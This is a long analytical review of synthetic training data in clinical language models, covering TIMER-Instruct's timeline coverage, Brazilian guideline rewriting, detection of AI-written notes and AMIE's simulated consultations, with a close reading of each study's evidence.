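Tagging records as real or AI-written has the best support. Kanabar and Gastpar's theoretical work showed that knowing which records are real can make a mixed dataset much more useful. But a yes-or-no tag doesn't suit a note that an AI scribe drafted and a doctor rewrote. Storing the draft with the signed note would show developers how much the clinician had changed, which the scribe's vendor at Davis already calculated. Tags would also need to stay with text that clinicians copy from one note to another.

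The case for a fixed minimum share of real data is weaker. He et al. suggest that 50 to 75 per cent may be necessary, based largely on small models trained on 5,000 reports or a few thousand images, but they acknowledge that the right level probably varies. Kazdan et al. found the number of real examples more informative than the percentage. A dataset can also be 75 per cent real and still contain no cases of a particular rare disease. Requiring enough real cases of important rare conditions would address the problem more directly.

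Sign-off can catch many errors if clinicians read the draft carefully, but a signature alone doesn't show that anyone checked for omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. According to the review, omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Omissions were the main failure He and colleagues found in the X-ray reports. They were also the most common error at Davis, affecting 18 per cent of the drafts that physicians assessed.

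Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, proposes that hospitals keep "Human Vaults" of verified documents written without generative AI. Future clinical models would train only on these documents. Software would mark all AI-assisted entries with either a log of their origin or a hidden pattern in their wording. A log seems more practical, since editing could weaken a hidden pattern and the standard phrases in medical notes leave few word choices in which to hide one.

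A protected vault of human-written notes would be valuable for testing and as a source of real data, but training only on such notes is harder to justify. Shih relies on the claim that synthetic training inevitably causes collapse, which doesn't hold for chains of models that keep their real data. The vault could also have poor coverage, because as AI drafting spreads, the remaining human-written notes may come mainly from certain specialties or from clinicians who avoid the tools, and old notes won't cover new treatments. Shih acknowledges that vaults would shrink the available data and could preserve past biases, and calls the predicted harm to hospitals speculative.

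### Detecting untagged text

Where tags are missing, a developer could try to detect AI-written text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, screen whole collections using three measures. These are the variety of words, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is the distance between a collection and known human text:

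s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here *f* contains the collection's three measurements, μ contains their averages in human text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. The distance grows when a measurement is unusually high or low, so in principle it could flag both the shrinking vocabulary of the X-ray reports and the growing vocabulary of the glaucoma notes.

Clinical notes are repetitive, which can make human writing look synthetic. With a simple threshold, SynthSentry wrongly flagged 21.1 per cent of clean clinical documents as synthetic, against a target of 5 per cent. Setting the threshold with 100 separate documents reduced this to 4.4 per cent. The "clinical" documents came from templates, not from a hospital, and the synthetic text in the other tests came from very small models or handwritten templates. Myakala and colleagues did not test text from a recursive chain.

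Removing too many suspicious documents can also delete genuine information. In one small test, removing the 75 per cent of the data with the highest suspicion scores also removed two or three of the eight documents that contained the facts the model needed to learn. In a medical dataset, the lost documents could include the only notes on a rare disease.

Hospitals know when they introduced AI drafting, so they can treat earlier notes as human-written without running a detector. For later notes, a detector is a poor substitute for tags, because SynthSentry has no results for AI drafts that clinicians have edited.

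## TIMER-Instruct: synthetic questions spread across a patient's record

Some questions about a patient can only be answered by combining several entries in the record. Cui and colleagues, at Stanford, built TIMER to train and test models on questions that draw on several visits over years. It consists of TIMER-Instruct, a method for making synthetic instruction pairs from real records, and TIMER-Bench, a set of test questions. Each pair comes with the dates of the entries it is based on, and the team used these dates to show that the generated questions were mostly about the beginning and end of a patient's history.

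One example is a question about how a lung cancer patient's response to treatment changed after doctors found a mutation in EGFR, a gene that some cancer drugs target, and why the patient went back to the first treatment.

| Date | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Diagnosis; chemotherapy begins and works well |
| May 2020 | Genetic test finds the EGFR mutation; switch to a targeted drug |
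| August 2020 to June 2021 | The tumour shrinks |
| September 2021 | The tumour resists the drug and grows again |
| January to December 2022 | The original chemotherapy again, with excellent control |

The first and last entries show chemotherapy working in 2020 and again in 2022. A model that used only those two entries might miss that anything had gone wrong, because the reason for the return to chemotherapy is in the September 2021 entry.

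### Where clinicians' questions fall

Earlier instruction data gave models little practice at answering questions that span a long patient record. For example, the synthetic set MIMIC-Instr draws on intensive-care stays that average 7.2 days, and 84.5 per cent of its patients have only one visit.

MedAlign's records cover 10.7 years on average, but its questions cluster near the end. Cui and colleagues found that 55.3 per cent of the questions fall in the last quarter of the timeline, 47.0 per cent in the last 15 per cent, and 29.5 per cent in the last 5 per cent, which is about six months of an average record.

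They attribute this mainly to the effort of reading a long history, but MedAlign's design suggests another cause. Fleming and colleagues collected the instructions before anyone had opened a record, by asking clinicians to imagine a typical situation in their daily practice. They later had the answers written as if each question had come on the record's last date. One instruction was to summarize the most recent annual check-up. Reading effort may have shaped the answers, but much of the clustering probably reflects what clinicians want to know. A training set with the same clustering isn't necessarily biased, though it leaves out questions like the one about the lung cancer.

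### How TIMER-Instruct makes its pairs

Cui and colleagues posted a preprint on TIMER-Instruct in March 2025, and npj Digital Medicine published the work the same year. According to the preprint, the team took de-identified records from a medical centre's research database and cut each patient's timeline into chunks that would fit the student model's 16,000-token limit. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read each chunk as a list of dated events and wrote ten question-answer pairs, giving the date of the visit each pair was based on. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 of these pairs.

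To compare patients whose records cover different lengths of time, they converted each date into a relative position:

P = (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

Here T is the date of an entry that the pair relies on, and T_min and T_max are the dates of the first and last visits in the chunk. The lung cancer timeline runs for 35 months, and the tumour became resistant 20 months in, so P for the resistance is 20/35, or about 0.57. For the genetic test, P is 0.11. A training set restricted to the last quarter of this timeline would start in about April 2022 and contain only the second, successful course of chemotherapy.

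The formula uses calendar time, so two years with few visits count as much as two years of weekly appointments. It also measures position within a chunk, so for a patient with a long record, the middle of a chunk could be near the beginning or end of the whole history.

TIMER-Instruct uses a single round of distillation, and every question starts from a real patient's record. The preprint still mentions model collapse as a continuing concern with synthetic data and cites Kazdan and colleagues, who found that collapse can be avoided if the real data stays in the training set. (Sanmi Koyejo is an author of both papers.) The collapse results concern repeated training, whereas the danger for TIMER-Instruct is that the student models inherit gaps in the questions Gemini generated.

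### The neglected middle

Gemini's questions clustered at the early and recent ends of the timeline, with few in between, even though the prompt told it to make the ten pairs "cover the entire EHR context window". Asking a generator for full coverage evidently isn't enough to get it.

The likely cause is the "lost in the middle" problem, a known weakness in how models process long inputs. *Found in the Middle* (2024) reports that models attend more to documents at the start and end of a prompt, even after the documents have been shuffled. A patient's record is in date order, so the middle of the prompt holds the middle of the history. If Gemini attended less to that part, this would explain why the training data has fewer questions about it. Cui and colleagues didn't test this by changing the order of the visits, and there are other possible explanations. For example, a first visit often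 includes a full history, which provides more material for questions.

Another generator might overlook a different part of the record. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, and that the effect varies with the task and the length of the text. The general problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Savaal* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a complete scientific paper and asked for 20 quiz questions, many of which missed the paper's key ideas.

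### Results on long records

The main tests were MedAlign's 303 questions with clinician-written answers and 402 TIMER-Bench questions about patients who were not in the training data. Every TIMER-Bench question relies on more than one date. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was complete. The MedInstruct row gives results for Llama 3.1 tuned on the instruction set made for AlpaCare.

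| Model | MedAlign: correct / complete (%) | TIMER-Bench: correct / complete (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 46.5 / 29.7 | 58.0 / 34.6 |
| Llama with MedInstruct | 45.9 / 27.7 | 59.5 / 38.8 |
| Llama with TIMER-Instruct | 53.5 / 37.3 | 64.7 / 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 58.4 / 41.9 | 67.4 / 53.5 |
| Qwen with TIMER-Instruct | 60.4 / 43.2 | 69.2 / 53.0 |

The reported margins of error are mostly about 5 to 6 points on MedAlign and 4 to 5 on TIMER-Bench. The preprint labels them standard deviations, but they are the right size for 95 per cent confidence intervals on tests of this length. If they are confidence intervals, Llama's rise in complete answers on TIMER-Bench, from 34.6 to 46.3 per cent, is the only one of its four gains where the intervals don't overlap. The rise in correct answers on MedAlign is 21 questions.

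Direct comparisons give firmer evidence that tuning improved Llama. When GPT-4o-mini chose between the tuned and untuned Llama's answers to the same MedAlign question, the tuned model's share of wins was 23.8 points higher, so I think the improvement is real. Qwen's changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Untuned Qwen also outscored tuned Llama on both tests, so the choice of base model mattered more than the tuning.

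MedInstruct barely changed the share of correct answers. Cui and colleagues conclude that short medical questions don't prepare a model for long records, which fits the poor results that Fleming and colleagues had with medically tuned versions of Llama 2. However, TIMER-Instruct led MedInstruct in direct comparisons by only 6.3 points on MedAlign and 8.5 on TIMER-Bench, and chance could explain those leads. MedInstruct may also have improved the answers in ways that can't be measured by marking them correct or incorrect.

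The comparison also changes more than the timing of the questions. TIMER-Instruct trained Llama on long, dated records in much the same format as the tests, while MedInstruct contains no patient records of this kind. That difference alone could explain the gain over MedInstruct.

### Recent, edge and uniform question sets

To isolate the effect of timing, the team also built three training sets of 5,000 pairs each from the same patients. The recent set draws on the last quarter of the timeline, the edge set favours both ends, as Gemini does by default, and the uniform set spreads the questions evenly. They also made a second version of TIMER-Bench with 248 questions spread evenly across visits. The table gives the percentages of correct and complete answers from Llama after training on each set.

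| Test | Untuned | Recent set | Edge set | Uniform set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlign (mostly recent) | 46.5 / 29.7 | 55.5 / 34.3 | 53.5 / 37.3 | 50.8 / 33.7 |
| TIMER-Bench, edge | 58.0 / 34.6 | 63.9 / 40.6 | 64.7 / 46.3 | 65.2 / 42.5 |
| TIMER-Bench, uniform | 58.5 / 33.5 | 63.7 / 39.9 | 61.7 / 43.6 | 64.5 / 43.6 |

The models tuned on the three sets all beat the untuned model on every test, and the differences between them are small. On the uniform test, where even coverage should matter most, the model tuned on the uniform set answered 160 questions correctly, compared with 158 for the recent set and 153 for the edge set. These gaps are smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is about six points, or 15 questions. On MedAlign, the only test that clinicians wrote, the uniform set produced the lowest score of the three.

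Cui and colleagues put more weight on six direct comparisons. The model whose training matched the timing of the test won all six, which is a hint that matching helps. But in five of them it led by less than two points. The largest lead, 51.0 to 45.2 per cent for the uniform set over the recent set on the uniform test, could easily be due to chance with 248 questions. The preprint's claim that the uniform set "substantially" outperformed the recent one is too strong.

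The main results further weaken the case for even coverage. The preprint reports that Llama gained an average of 7.3 points on MedAlign and 9.2 on TIMER-Bench, but the scores behind both gains match those of the edge set. The best-known evidence for TIMER-Instruct therefore comes from training data that neglects the middle of the record, which is the problem the method is supposed to correct. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on patient records, and it remains unproven that covering them evenly adds to it. A test with several thousand questions, some of which depend on events in the middle years, could settle this.

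### A test written and marked by models

Gemini generated both the training pairs and TIMER-Bench. A student model trained on Gemini's answers learns what Gemini tends to mention, so the test may favor the student for answering like its teacher, as AlpaCare's did. If Gemini missed an event in the middle of a record, its reference answer would omit the event, and a student that also omitted it could still get full marks.

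Three clinicians reviewed 100 of the TIMER-Bench pairs. Their average scores out of 100 were 95 for clinical relevance, 80 for the complexity of the reasoning over time, and 98 for accuracy. They disagreed widely on complexity, with individual scores of 63, 77 and 99. For privacy reasons, the clinicians didn't see the patients' records, so their accuracy scores could reflect only whether an answer was medically plausible, not whether it was true of the patient.

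A later Stanford project with some of the same authors did a fuller check. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) had 15 physicians check 675 model-written questions against the complete charts. The physicians judged 92.0 per cent of the answers consistent with the chart and 89.8 per cent complete. The generator was a newer Gemini model, so TIMER-Bench's answers could well contain at least as many errors.

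The judge has had only a coarse check. Its scores for five models on MedAlign closely followed clinicians' rankings, but those models ranged from GPT-4 to a weak 7-billion-parameter one, which makes them much easier to rank than three versions of Llama that differ by a few points. The judge also scores GPT-4 as 42 per cent correct on MedAlign in the check but 63 per cent in a later table of the preprint, so the set-up probably differed.

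One published example shows how loose the assessment could be. A TIMER-Bench question asks what happened at the follow-up appointments after a visit for an ankle sprain on 13 February 2017. Both the tuned and the untuned Llama began their answers with a "follow-up" on 23 January, three weeks before that visit. The accompanying analysis criticizes the untuned model for confusing the order of events and praises the tuned one for getting it right.

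### What a count of distinct words would miss

The three training sets would score almost the same on the usual measures of variety. They have the same number of instruction-response pairs from the same patients, and the typical lengths of instructions and of responses barely differ between sets. A count of distinct words, or of the verb-object pairs used to assess AlpaCare's data, would probably not reveal that one set covers only a quarter of the timeline.

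Dates make this kind of gap visible, and recording them as the generator writes takes almost no extra work. Developers could also label and count other properties, such as the patient's age group or the department that wrote the note. Spreading questions evenly across a timeline still doesn't guarantee that they cover what matters, because an uneventful year gets as many questions as the year a cancer came back.

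TIMER-Instruct's prompt asks for questions across the whole record, but unlike the prompt for TIMER-Bench, it doesn't ask for questions that connect events over time. The dates don't fix this, because a set could be spread evenly across the record even if most questions were about only one visit each.

One remedy is to have ordinary programs choose the topic and period instead of the generator. In *A Cost-Effective Multimodal LLM Reasoning Framework for Question Answering* (2026), programs chose the variables and time windows for about 41,000 multiple-choice questions on intensive-care data and calculated the answers. GPT-5.5 then varied the wording and made the wrong options more convincing. A developer can therefore check coverage and wording separately. Google similarly used programs to write questions for MedGemma, its open medical model. According to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025),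 tuning on them helped most with questions that connect several entries in a record. However, those records were synthetic and contained no clinical notes, which are much harder for a program to query.

Cahoon and colleagues found a way to generate questions from real notes. A model first extracts dated facts from one short stretch of the record at a time, so the middle years are read as closely as the rest. The generator then receives the combined list, with duplicates removed. It must write questions about events from the last two years, about older events, and about several events together. The team used the method to build a test, but it would work equally well for training data.

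### Long records since TIMER

Newer models still have trouble with questions that span visits. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78 per cent of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of responses, the record supported 99.2 per cent of the facts the models gave, so their main fault was omitting facts. Asked about one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported episodes in December 2020 and May 2022 but missed admissions in June and August 2022, when a key enzyme level was normal. A doctor relying on that answer could misjudge the cause of the patient's new pain.

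Part of the problem is what the model gets to read. Models given only the most recent notes did worse when the evidence was far back in the record, while models that searched the record first showed no significant drop. Searching did not solve the problem of combining visits, though, and under every method models scored 10 to 20 points lower on questions that needed several pieces of evidence than on simpler ones.

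Giving a model the full record doesn't ensure that it can track changes over time either. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) turned hospital records into dialogues and gave four models the full text. The models found a single lab value 78 to 84 per cent of the time, but correctly described a trend across visits only 26 to 47 per cent of the time. This supports TIMER's premise that reading an entry and following a patient over time are different skills.

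TIMER-Bench also leaves part of the second skill untested. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls it useful for measuring reasoning over time, but points out that it doesn't test whether a model can tell when new information replaces the old and when it adds to it. In the lung cancer record, the return to chemotherapy replaces the targeted drug as the current treatment, while the EGFR mutation remains part of the patient's history. A model that treated the chemotherapy as an addition could list the targeted drug as a current treatment.

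Records also often lack the answer to a reasonable question. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test built on 100 patient timelines, includes questions that can't be answered from the record, to check whether a model will respond that the answer is missing. Neither of TIMER's prompts includes an instruction to write such questions, so its training pairs probably contain few examples of that response.

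## Brazilian clinical guidelines rewritten by several models

AlpaCare's synthetic pairs seem mostly to have taught a model how to answer, and TIMER-Instruct's gave models practice with long records. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, used synthetic text to teach a model new facts from Brazil's official treatment guidelines. Four other models rewrote the guidelines thousands of times, and training on the results raised the student model's score on open questions from 28 to 86 per cent. In a separate run, the student model wrote its own training text and learned much less, for reasons that are less clear than the paper suggests.

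### Why the knowledge was missing

Brazil's public health system, SUS, serves more than 200 million people. Its managers must follow the clinical guidelines, which set diagnostic criteria, treatments, doses and monitoring. General models have learned mostly from English-language medicine, so their advice often follows another country's guidance. Silva's *Avaliação de Modelos de Linguagem para o Suporte à Decisão Médica* tested two older models on 20 exam cases, chosen because Brazilian and foreign guidance differ on them. For example, Brazil starts cervical cancer screening at 25, while the foreign guidance used for comparison starts at 21. GPT-4 followed SUS rules 84 per cent of the time and Llama-3-70B 42 per cent, although both were prompted to act as a primary care doctor in Brazil. Translated training data would not close the gap, because translation misses local matters such as endemic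 diseases, as *MedPT*, by Farber, Brito and colleagues, points out.

Training a model on the guidelines alone gives it little text to learn from. Brazil has only 178 of them, which came to 5.4 million tokens after the team shortened the longest. MediTron, a medical model from 2023, was trained on 46.7 billion. A guideline may also give a dose only once, whereas a model needs to be trained on hundreds or thousands of different versions of a fact to learn it, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024).

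They tested this with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, and four-choice questions that Llama 3 8B had to answer without the text in front of it. Without further training, the model scored 39.5 per cent, and training on the original text lowered its score. Training on repeated paraphrases helped, but the gains shrank quickly. In a third method, GPT-4 listed the people, places and concepts in each article, then wrote about how pairs and triplets of them were related. Training on 455 million tokens of this text raised the score to 56.2 per cent, a much larger gain than paraphrasing gave.

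The generated text added no facts, but it stated connections that the originals left implicit. If one passage links a drug to an enzyme and another links the enzyme to a side effect, a generated passage can link the drug to the side effect directly. Abonizio and colleagues report no training run on the original guidelines, so their case for rewriting the guidelines relies on earlier work like this.

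### From 178 guidelines to 17,800 documents

The four generators were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. Each wrote ten documents per guideline in each format.

| Format | Guidelines covered | Documents from all four generators |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 178 | 7,120 |
| Encyclopedia-style article | 178 | 7,120 |
| Questions with reasoned answers | 89 | 3,560 |

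The documents contain about 70 million tokens, 13 times as many as the guidelines. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the documents for three passes of continued pretraining.

One rule shows what the formats do. According to Ministério da Saúde's *Protocolo Clínico e Diretrizes Terapêuticas Diabete Melito Tipo 2* (2026), the health ministry's guideline on type 2 diabetes, people with normal fasting glucose should repeat screening every three years, and people with pre-diabetes every year. These rewrites are invented examples:

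| Format | The rule rewritten |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Reassess patients with pre-diabetes annually. If fasting glucose is normal, repeat the test after three years. |
| Article | In Brazil's public health system, the interval between screenings for type 2 diabetes depends on the last result. It is three years after a fasting glucose below 100 mg/dL and one year after a result in the pre-diabetes range. |
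| Question and answer | When should a 50-year-old with a fasting glucose of 92 mg/dL have another test? In three years, because a result below 100 is normal. |

The team cut the longest guidelines at 120,000 characters to fit the generators' input limits, which removed 38 per cent of the collection's text. It prompted the generators for paraphrases that preserved all clinical content, but the documents they produced are too short to contain all of it. The shortened guidelines average about 30,000 tokens, while the documents from the four generators average between 3,500 and 4,600, so each document is closer to a summary.

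### The two tests

HealthBench-BR has 1,780 true-or-false statements. GPT-5.2 wrote them in pairs, one faithful to a guideline and one with a changed detail, such as a dose or a monitoring interval. For the diabetes rule, the false version might give the screening interval as five years. Guessing would score 50 per cent. PCDT-QA has 890 open questions, and GPT-4.1 marks each answer right or wrong against a reference.

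After pretraining, the team used reinforcement learning on half of the true-or-false statements. The student model generated 16 answers to each, and the team rewarded answers that had the correct verdict and at least 50 words of reasoning. The table gives scores on the other half of each test. "Search" means a program found relevant passages in the guidelines and added them to the prompt.

| Model | True or false (%) | Open questions (%) |
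|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 59.4 | 27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| Documents from one generator | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| Documents from four generators | 71.1 | 86.3 |
| Four generators, then reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained, with search | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| Four generators, reinforcement learning and search | 94.0 | 93.3 |

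The trained student beat every commercial model in the study, but the untrained Qwen did slightly better than the student when it could search the guidelines, which needs no synthetic data. Yang and colleagues also found that search beat training, with 56.2 per cent for training, 60.4 for search and 62.6 for both. Synthetic training text is therefore most useful where search isn't possible, or as an addition to search.

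The true-or-false score rose less than the open-question score until reinforcement learning. One reason may be that the generated documents present all their content as true. The untrained Qwen answered "true" 49.9 per cent of the time, about right for a balanced test, and pretraining on synthetic text raised this to 58.9 per cent. A doctor who asks such a model to confirm a wrong dose is more likely to get a yes. After reinforcement learning, the four-generator model answered "true" 53.0 per cent of the time.

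The training also weakened some of the student's other skills. Its average on five other tests fell from 68.8 to 66.9 per cent with one generator and to 64.1 with four. The largest drop was in following instructions, from 79.7 to 69.3 per cent with four generators, and accuracy on questions from Brazilian medical residency exams fell from 67.8 to 63.3. These losses are catastrophic forgetting rather than model collapse. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced the loss slightly with one generator but made almost no difference with four.

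### Were the test guidelines in the training data?

The team split the guidelines into 89 for training and 89 for testing. The generators wrote question-and-answer documents only for the training half, so the student was never trained on questions about a test guideline. But the paraphrases and articles covered all 178 guidelines, so the student was trained on 80 rewrites of each test guideline.

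Including the test guidelines in the paraphrases and articles almost certainly accounts for most of the gain. Reinforcement learning alone, which used only the training half, improved accuracy on the open test questions by 1.5 points, while adding one generator's documents improved it by 38 points. The exact effect is unknown because no run left the test guidelines out, but learning the doses in one guideline helps little with another. The scores measure how well a model recalls documents it was trained on, which is what the team wanted. They are weak evidence of how the student would perform on a guideline it has never seen. The commercial models had no comparable preparation.

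Practice questions on the same guideline produced a smaller gain. Before reinforcement learning, the four-generator model scored 91.0 per cent on open questions about the training half and 86.3 per cent on those about the test half. The real benefit may be larger than this gap, because all the commercial models did slightly better on the test half, which suggests that its questions are easier.

### More generators or more text?

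Abonizio and colleagues compared the formats using GPT-4.1-mini as the only generator, then using all four generators. Each cell gives the true-or-false score, then the open-question score.

| Format | One generator (%) | Four generators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 62.8 / 52.4 | 63.6 / 73.0 |
| Articles | 64.2 / 60.9 | 69.7 / 76.9 |
| Paraphrases and articles | 63.0 / 65.4 | 68.4 / 83.8 |
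| All three formats | 69.6 / 66.3 | 71.1 / 86.3 |

Articles were more effective training data than paraphrases, perhaps because articles reorganise the material into explanations. The rise from 66.3 to 86.3 per cent on open questions is the strongest evidence for using several generators, since none of the four scored above 67.4 per cent alone. On true-or-false statements, the four together scored only 1.5 points higher than the best single generator, a difference that could be due to chance.

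The team credits the variety of the generators, but four generators also wrote four times as much text, and no run had one generator write all 17,800 documents. The experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the team's view, since it suggests that more paraphrases from one model would soon stop helping. It also shows that a single generator can keep producing useful text if the prompts keep changing the subject. The benefit may come from documents that cover different details. Using several models is one way to get them, because the models probably don't all leave out the same things. This benefit concerns factual recall, and using several generators has given a different result for safety training data.

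### When the student wrote its own training text

The team also had each generator write all three formats alone, and gave the student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same job.

| Generator | Tokens written (millions) | Average document (tokens) | True or false (%) | Open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (the student) | 7.1 | 1,594 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.4 | 3,471 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
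| GPT-5-nano | 15.7 | 3,522 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.1 | 4,065 | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.3 | 4,551 | 63.5 | 66.7 |

Self-written data gave the worst result, but it didn't harm recall of the guidelines. Accuracy on open questions rose from 27.9 to 50.1 per cent, and the true-or-false score barely changed. Sumit and colleagues' proof that a model learns nothing, on average, from exact samples of its own output doesn't apply here. Qwen wrote each document with a guideline in its prompt and then trained on the document alone, so the text contained information that Qwen couldn't have produced unaided. This was a single round of self-training with an outside source, which is very different from recursive training.

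Abonizio and colleagues blame the shortness of Qwen's documents. At 1,594 tokens, a document is about a twentieth as long as the average guideline, so it must leave out most doses, intervals and criteria. Less text also means less training. The format comparison roughly allows for this, because GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrases alone, or its articles alone, should come to about 7.2 million tokens, nearly the same as Qwen's entire output. The student model scored 52.4 per cent on open questions after training on the paraphrases and 60.9 per cent after training on the articles.

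With 445 questions, the result for paraphrases is too close to 50.1 to tell the two apart. The articles led to about 48 more correct answers, even though Qwen's text had the advantage of all three formats. The amount of text therefore probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of the 16-point gap between Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini.

A weaker generator could explain the rest. Qwen2.5-14B is the smallest of the three models whose size is in its name, and it may be worse at picking out what matters in a long Portuguese document. Size isn't a reliable guide, though, because GPT-OSS-20B is only slightly larger and did far better, while the huge Qwen3-235B did no better than GPT-5-nano. (Qwen3-235B's average document was longer than the 4,096-token limit in training, so the student never saw the end of many of them.)

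Qwen's text may also have been less varied, or closer to phrasing the student already tended to produce, in which case the student would learn less from each extra document. The study does not measure either possibility. It also does not report how many errors each generator made, and wrong details would lower the true-or-false score much as missing ones would.

Two further tests would help separate these explanations. In one, Qwen would generate as much text as GPT-4.1-mini did. In the other, clinicians would check a sample from each generator for mistakes and omissions. Until then, the result is a reason to prefer a generator that writes full, detailed documents, but it doesn't prove that a model can't benefit from training on its own rewrites of a good source.

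### What a source document protects against

Yang and colleagues kept the source text in the generator's prompt to reduce invented content. For Brazil, the source text also supplies the local rule, so the generator doesn't have to rely on a foreign one from its training. Because every rewrite starts from the original guideline, an error in one document doesn't pass into the next, as it would in a chain of models.

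A generator can still misstate its source. The three invented rewrites of the diabetes rule all omit the exception that people with three or more risk factors should be checked yearly even if their results are normal. A student model trained only on such rewrites would give the wrong interval for high-risk patients. Using four generators makes it less likely that every document omits the exception, but a shared tendency to simplify would affect all four. Abonizio and colleagues do not describe checking the generated documents against the guidelines.

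The source guidelines can also contain errors. The diabetes guideline defines pre-diabetes as a fasting glucose of 101 to 125 mg/dL in its text but 100 to 125 mg/dL in its table, so the text leaves a result of 100 unclassified. A generator could accurately reproduce either range.

Guidelines also go out of date. Pereira, Simone and colleagues (2025), in *Mapeamento da periodicidade de atualização dos protocolos clínicos e diretrizes terapêuticas*, examined 117 Brazilian protocols and found a median of six years between first publication and first update. At that rate, about 30 of the 178 guidelines would change each year. In February 2026, a month before the team finished collecting its sources, a new diabetes guideline replaced one less than two years old. A student model trained on documents generated in January would have learned a protocol that was revoked the next month. The official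 text can also lag behind policy. According to the Ministério da Saúde, SUS adopted fast-acting insulin analogues for type 2 diabetes in November 2024, 15 months before the new guideline.

With search, a hospital can update a guideline by replacing a file, but a model that has memorised the old version might not follow the new one. Before reinforcement learning, the four-generator model scored 71 to 74 per cent on true-or-false statements with search, compared with 88 to 90 for the untrained model. Abonizio and colleagues suspect that its training partly overrode the passages it was given. Its tendency to answer "true" may also have contributed, because search raised the same model's score on open questions to as much as 94.8 per cent. The passages came from the same guidelines as the training documents, so these tests don't show which the model would follow if they disagreed.

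## AMIE: repeated training on simulated consultations with a critic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that questions patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. Qwen generated its own training text once, using official guidelines, while AMIE went through several rounds of a similar process and learned partly from consultations in which it had played both doctor and patient. The preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu et al., 2024) introduced the system, and *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025), published in Nature, reported a fuller study.

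Training of this kind can cause model collapse, yet AMIE outscored physicians in a blinded test. It plausibly avoided collapse because every round included real data and outside information about diseases, and because the pipeline discarded failed consultations. It is much less certain how much the simulated consultations helped, because neither paper tests a version of AMIE trained without them.

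### Why real consultations weren't enough

Tu and colleagues had licensed 98,919 transcripts of visits to more than 1,000 US clinicians over ten years. They say they added simulated consultations because these transcripts covered only 168 conditions and reasons for visiting, and because they were full of slang, sarcasm, interruptions and unexplained references. The transcripts also came from face-to-face visits, which averaged about 150 turns, compared with 21 in the simulated chats.

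The real data stayed in the mix throughout.

| Real data | Amount used for training |
|---|---|
| Transcribed consultations | 89,027 |
| US medical exam questions | 11,450 |
| Exam questions with reasoning written by clinical experts | 191 |
| Long answers to health questions, written by experts | 64 |
| Clinicians' summaries of intensive-care notes | 65 |

The first round of training used only this material, and each later round added at most 11,686 simulated dialogues. If every dialogue counted equally, one round's simulated dialogues would be at most 12 per cent of the total. The simulated share was much higher for rare diseases. A round of simulation covered 5,230 conditions, and more than 5,000 of them had no real transcripts, so for those conditions AMIE was trained only on simulated consultations.

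The papers don't give the weight of each source in training, which could matter. Amin and colleagues show that when the synthetic share of each new batch is high enough, giving extra weight to the first, entirely real batch produces a better estimate of an average than weighting all the data equally.

### From a disease name to a training dialogue

Each round started from lists of diseases. The team generated four dialogues for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones, which it drew at random from two databases. Naming the disease in advance keeps it from being left out by chance, which can happen to rare findings when a model writes reports from little more than a heading.

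For each disease, a search engine retrieved 20 passages on the people it affects, 20 on its symptoms and 20 on its management. PaLM 2, the Google model on which AMIE is built, removed irrelevant passages. AMIE then used the rest to write vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients that include their symptoms, medical history, questions, diagnosis and management plan.

AMIE also played every role in the consultation. As the patient, it had the vignette and an instruction to answer honestly. As the doctor, it had no information about the patient and could ask at most two questions at a time. As a moderator, it decided when the conversation was over, normally once the doctor had given a diagnosis and a treatment plan and the patient had no more questions.

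A fourth copy of AMIE acted as a critic, with the correct diagnosis in its prompt. It assessed whether the doctor was empathetic, accurate and concise, and whether the doctor avoided repeating questions. The doctor also had to ask enough questions to identify at least two likely diagnoses, then work towards the right one.

In the inner loop, the doctor restarted the consultation with the same patient, using the critic's comments and the earlier dialogue. This happened twice, and the model's parameters didn't change. In the outer loop, the pipeline removed revised dialogues that were unsuccessful, such as those in which AMIE failed to suggest the right diagnosis. The team then trained AMIE on the rest, having it predict about three of the doctor's turns and three of the patient's from each dialogue. The new version played all the roles in the next round.

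Tu and colleagues don't report how many rounds they ran. They also don't say whether each round kept the earlier simulated dialogues, so it's unclear whether AMIE's synthetic data accumulated or was replaced.

### One consultation before and after criticism

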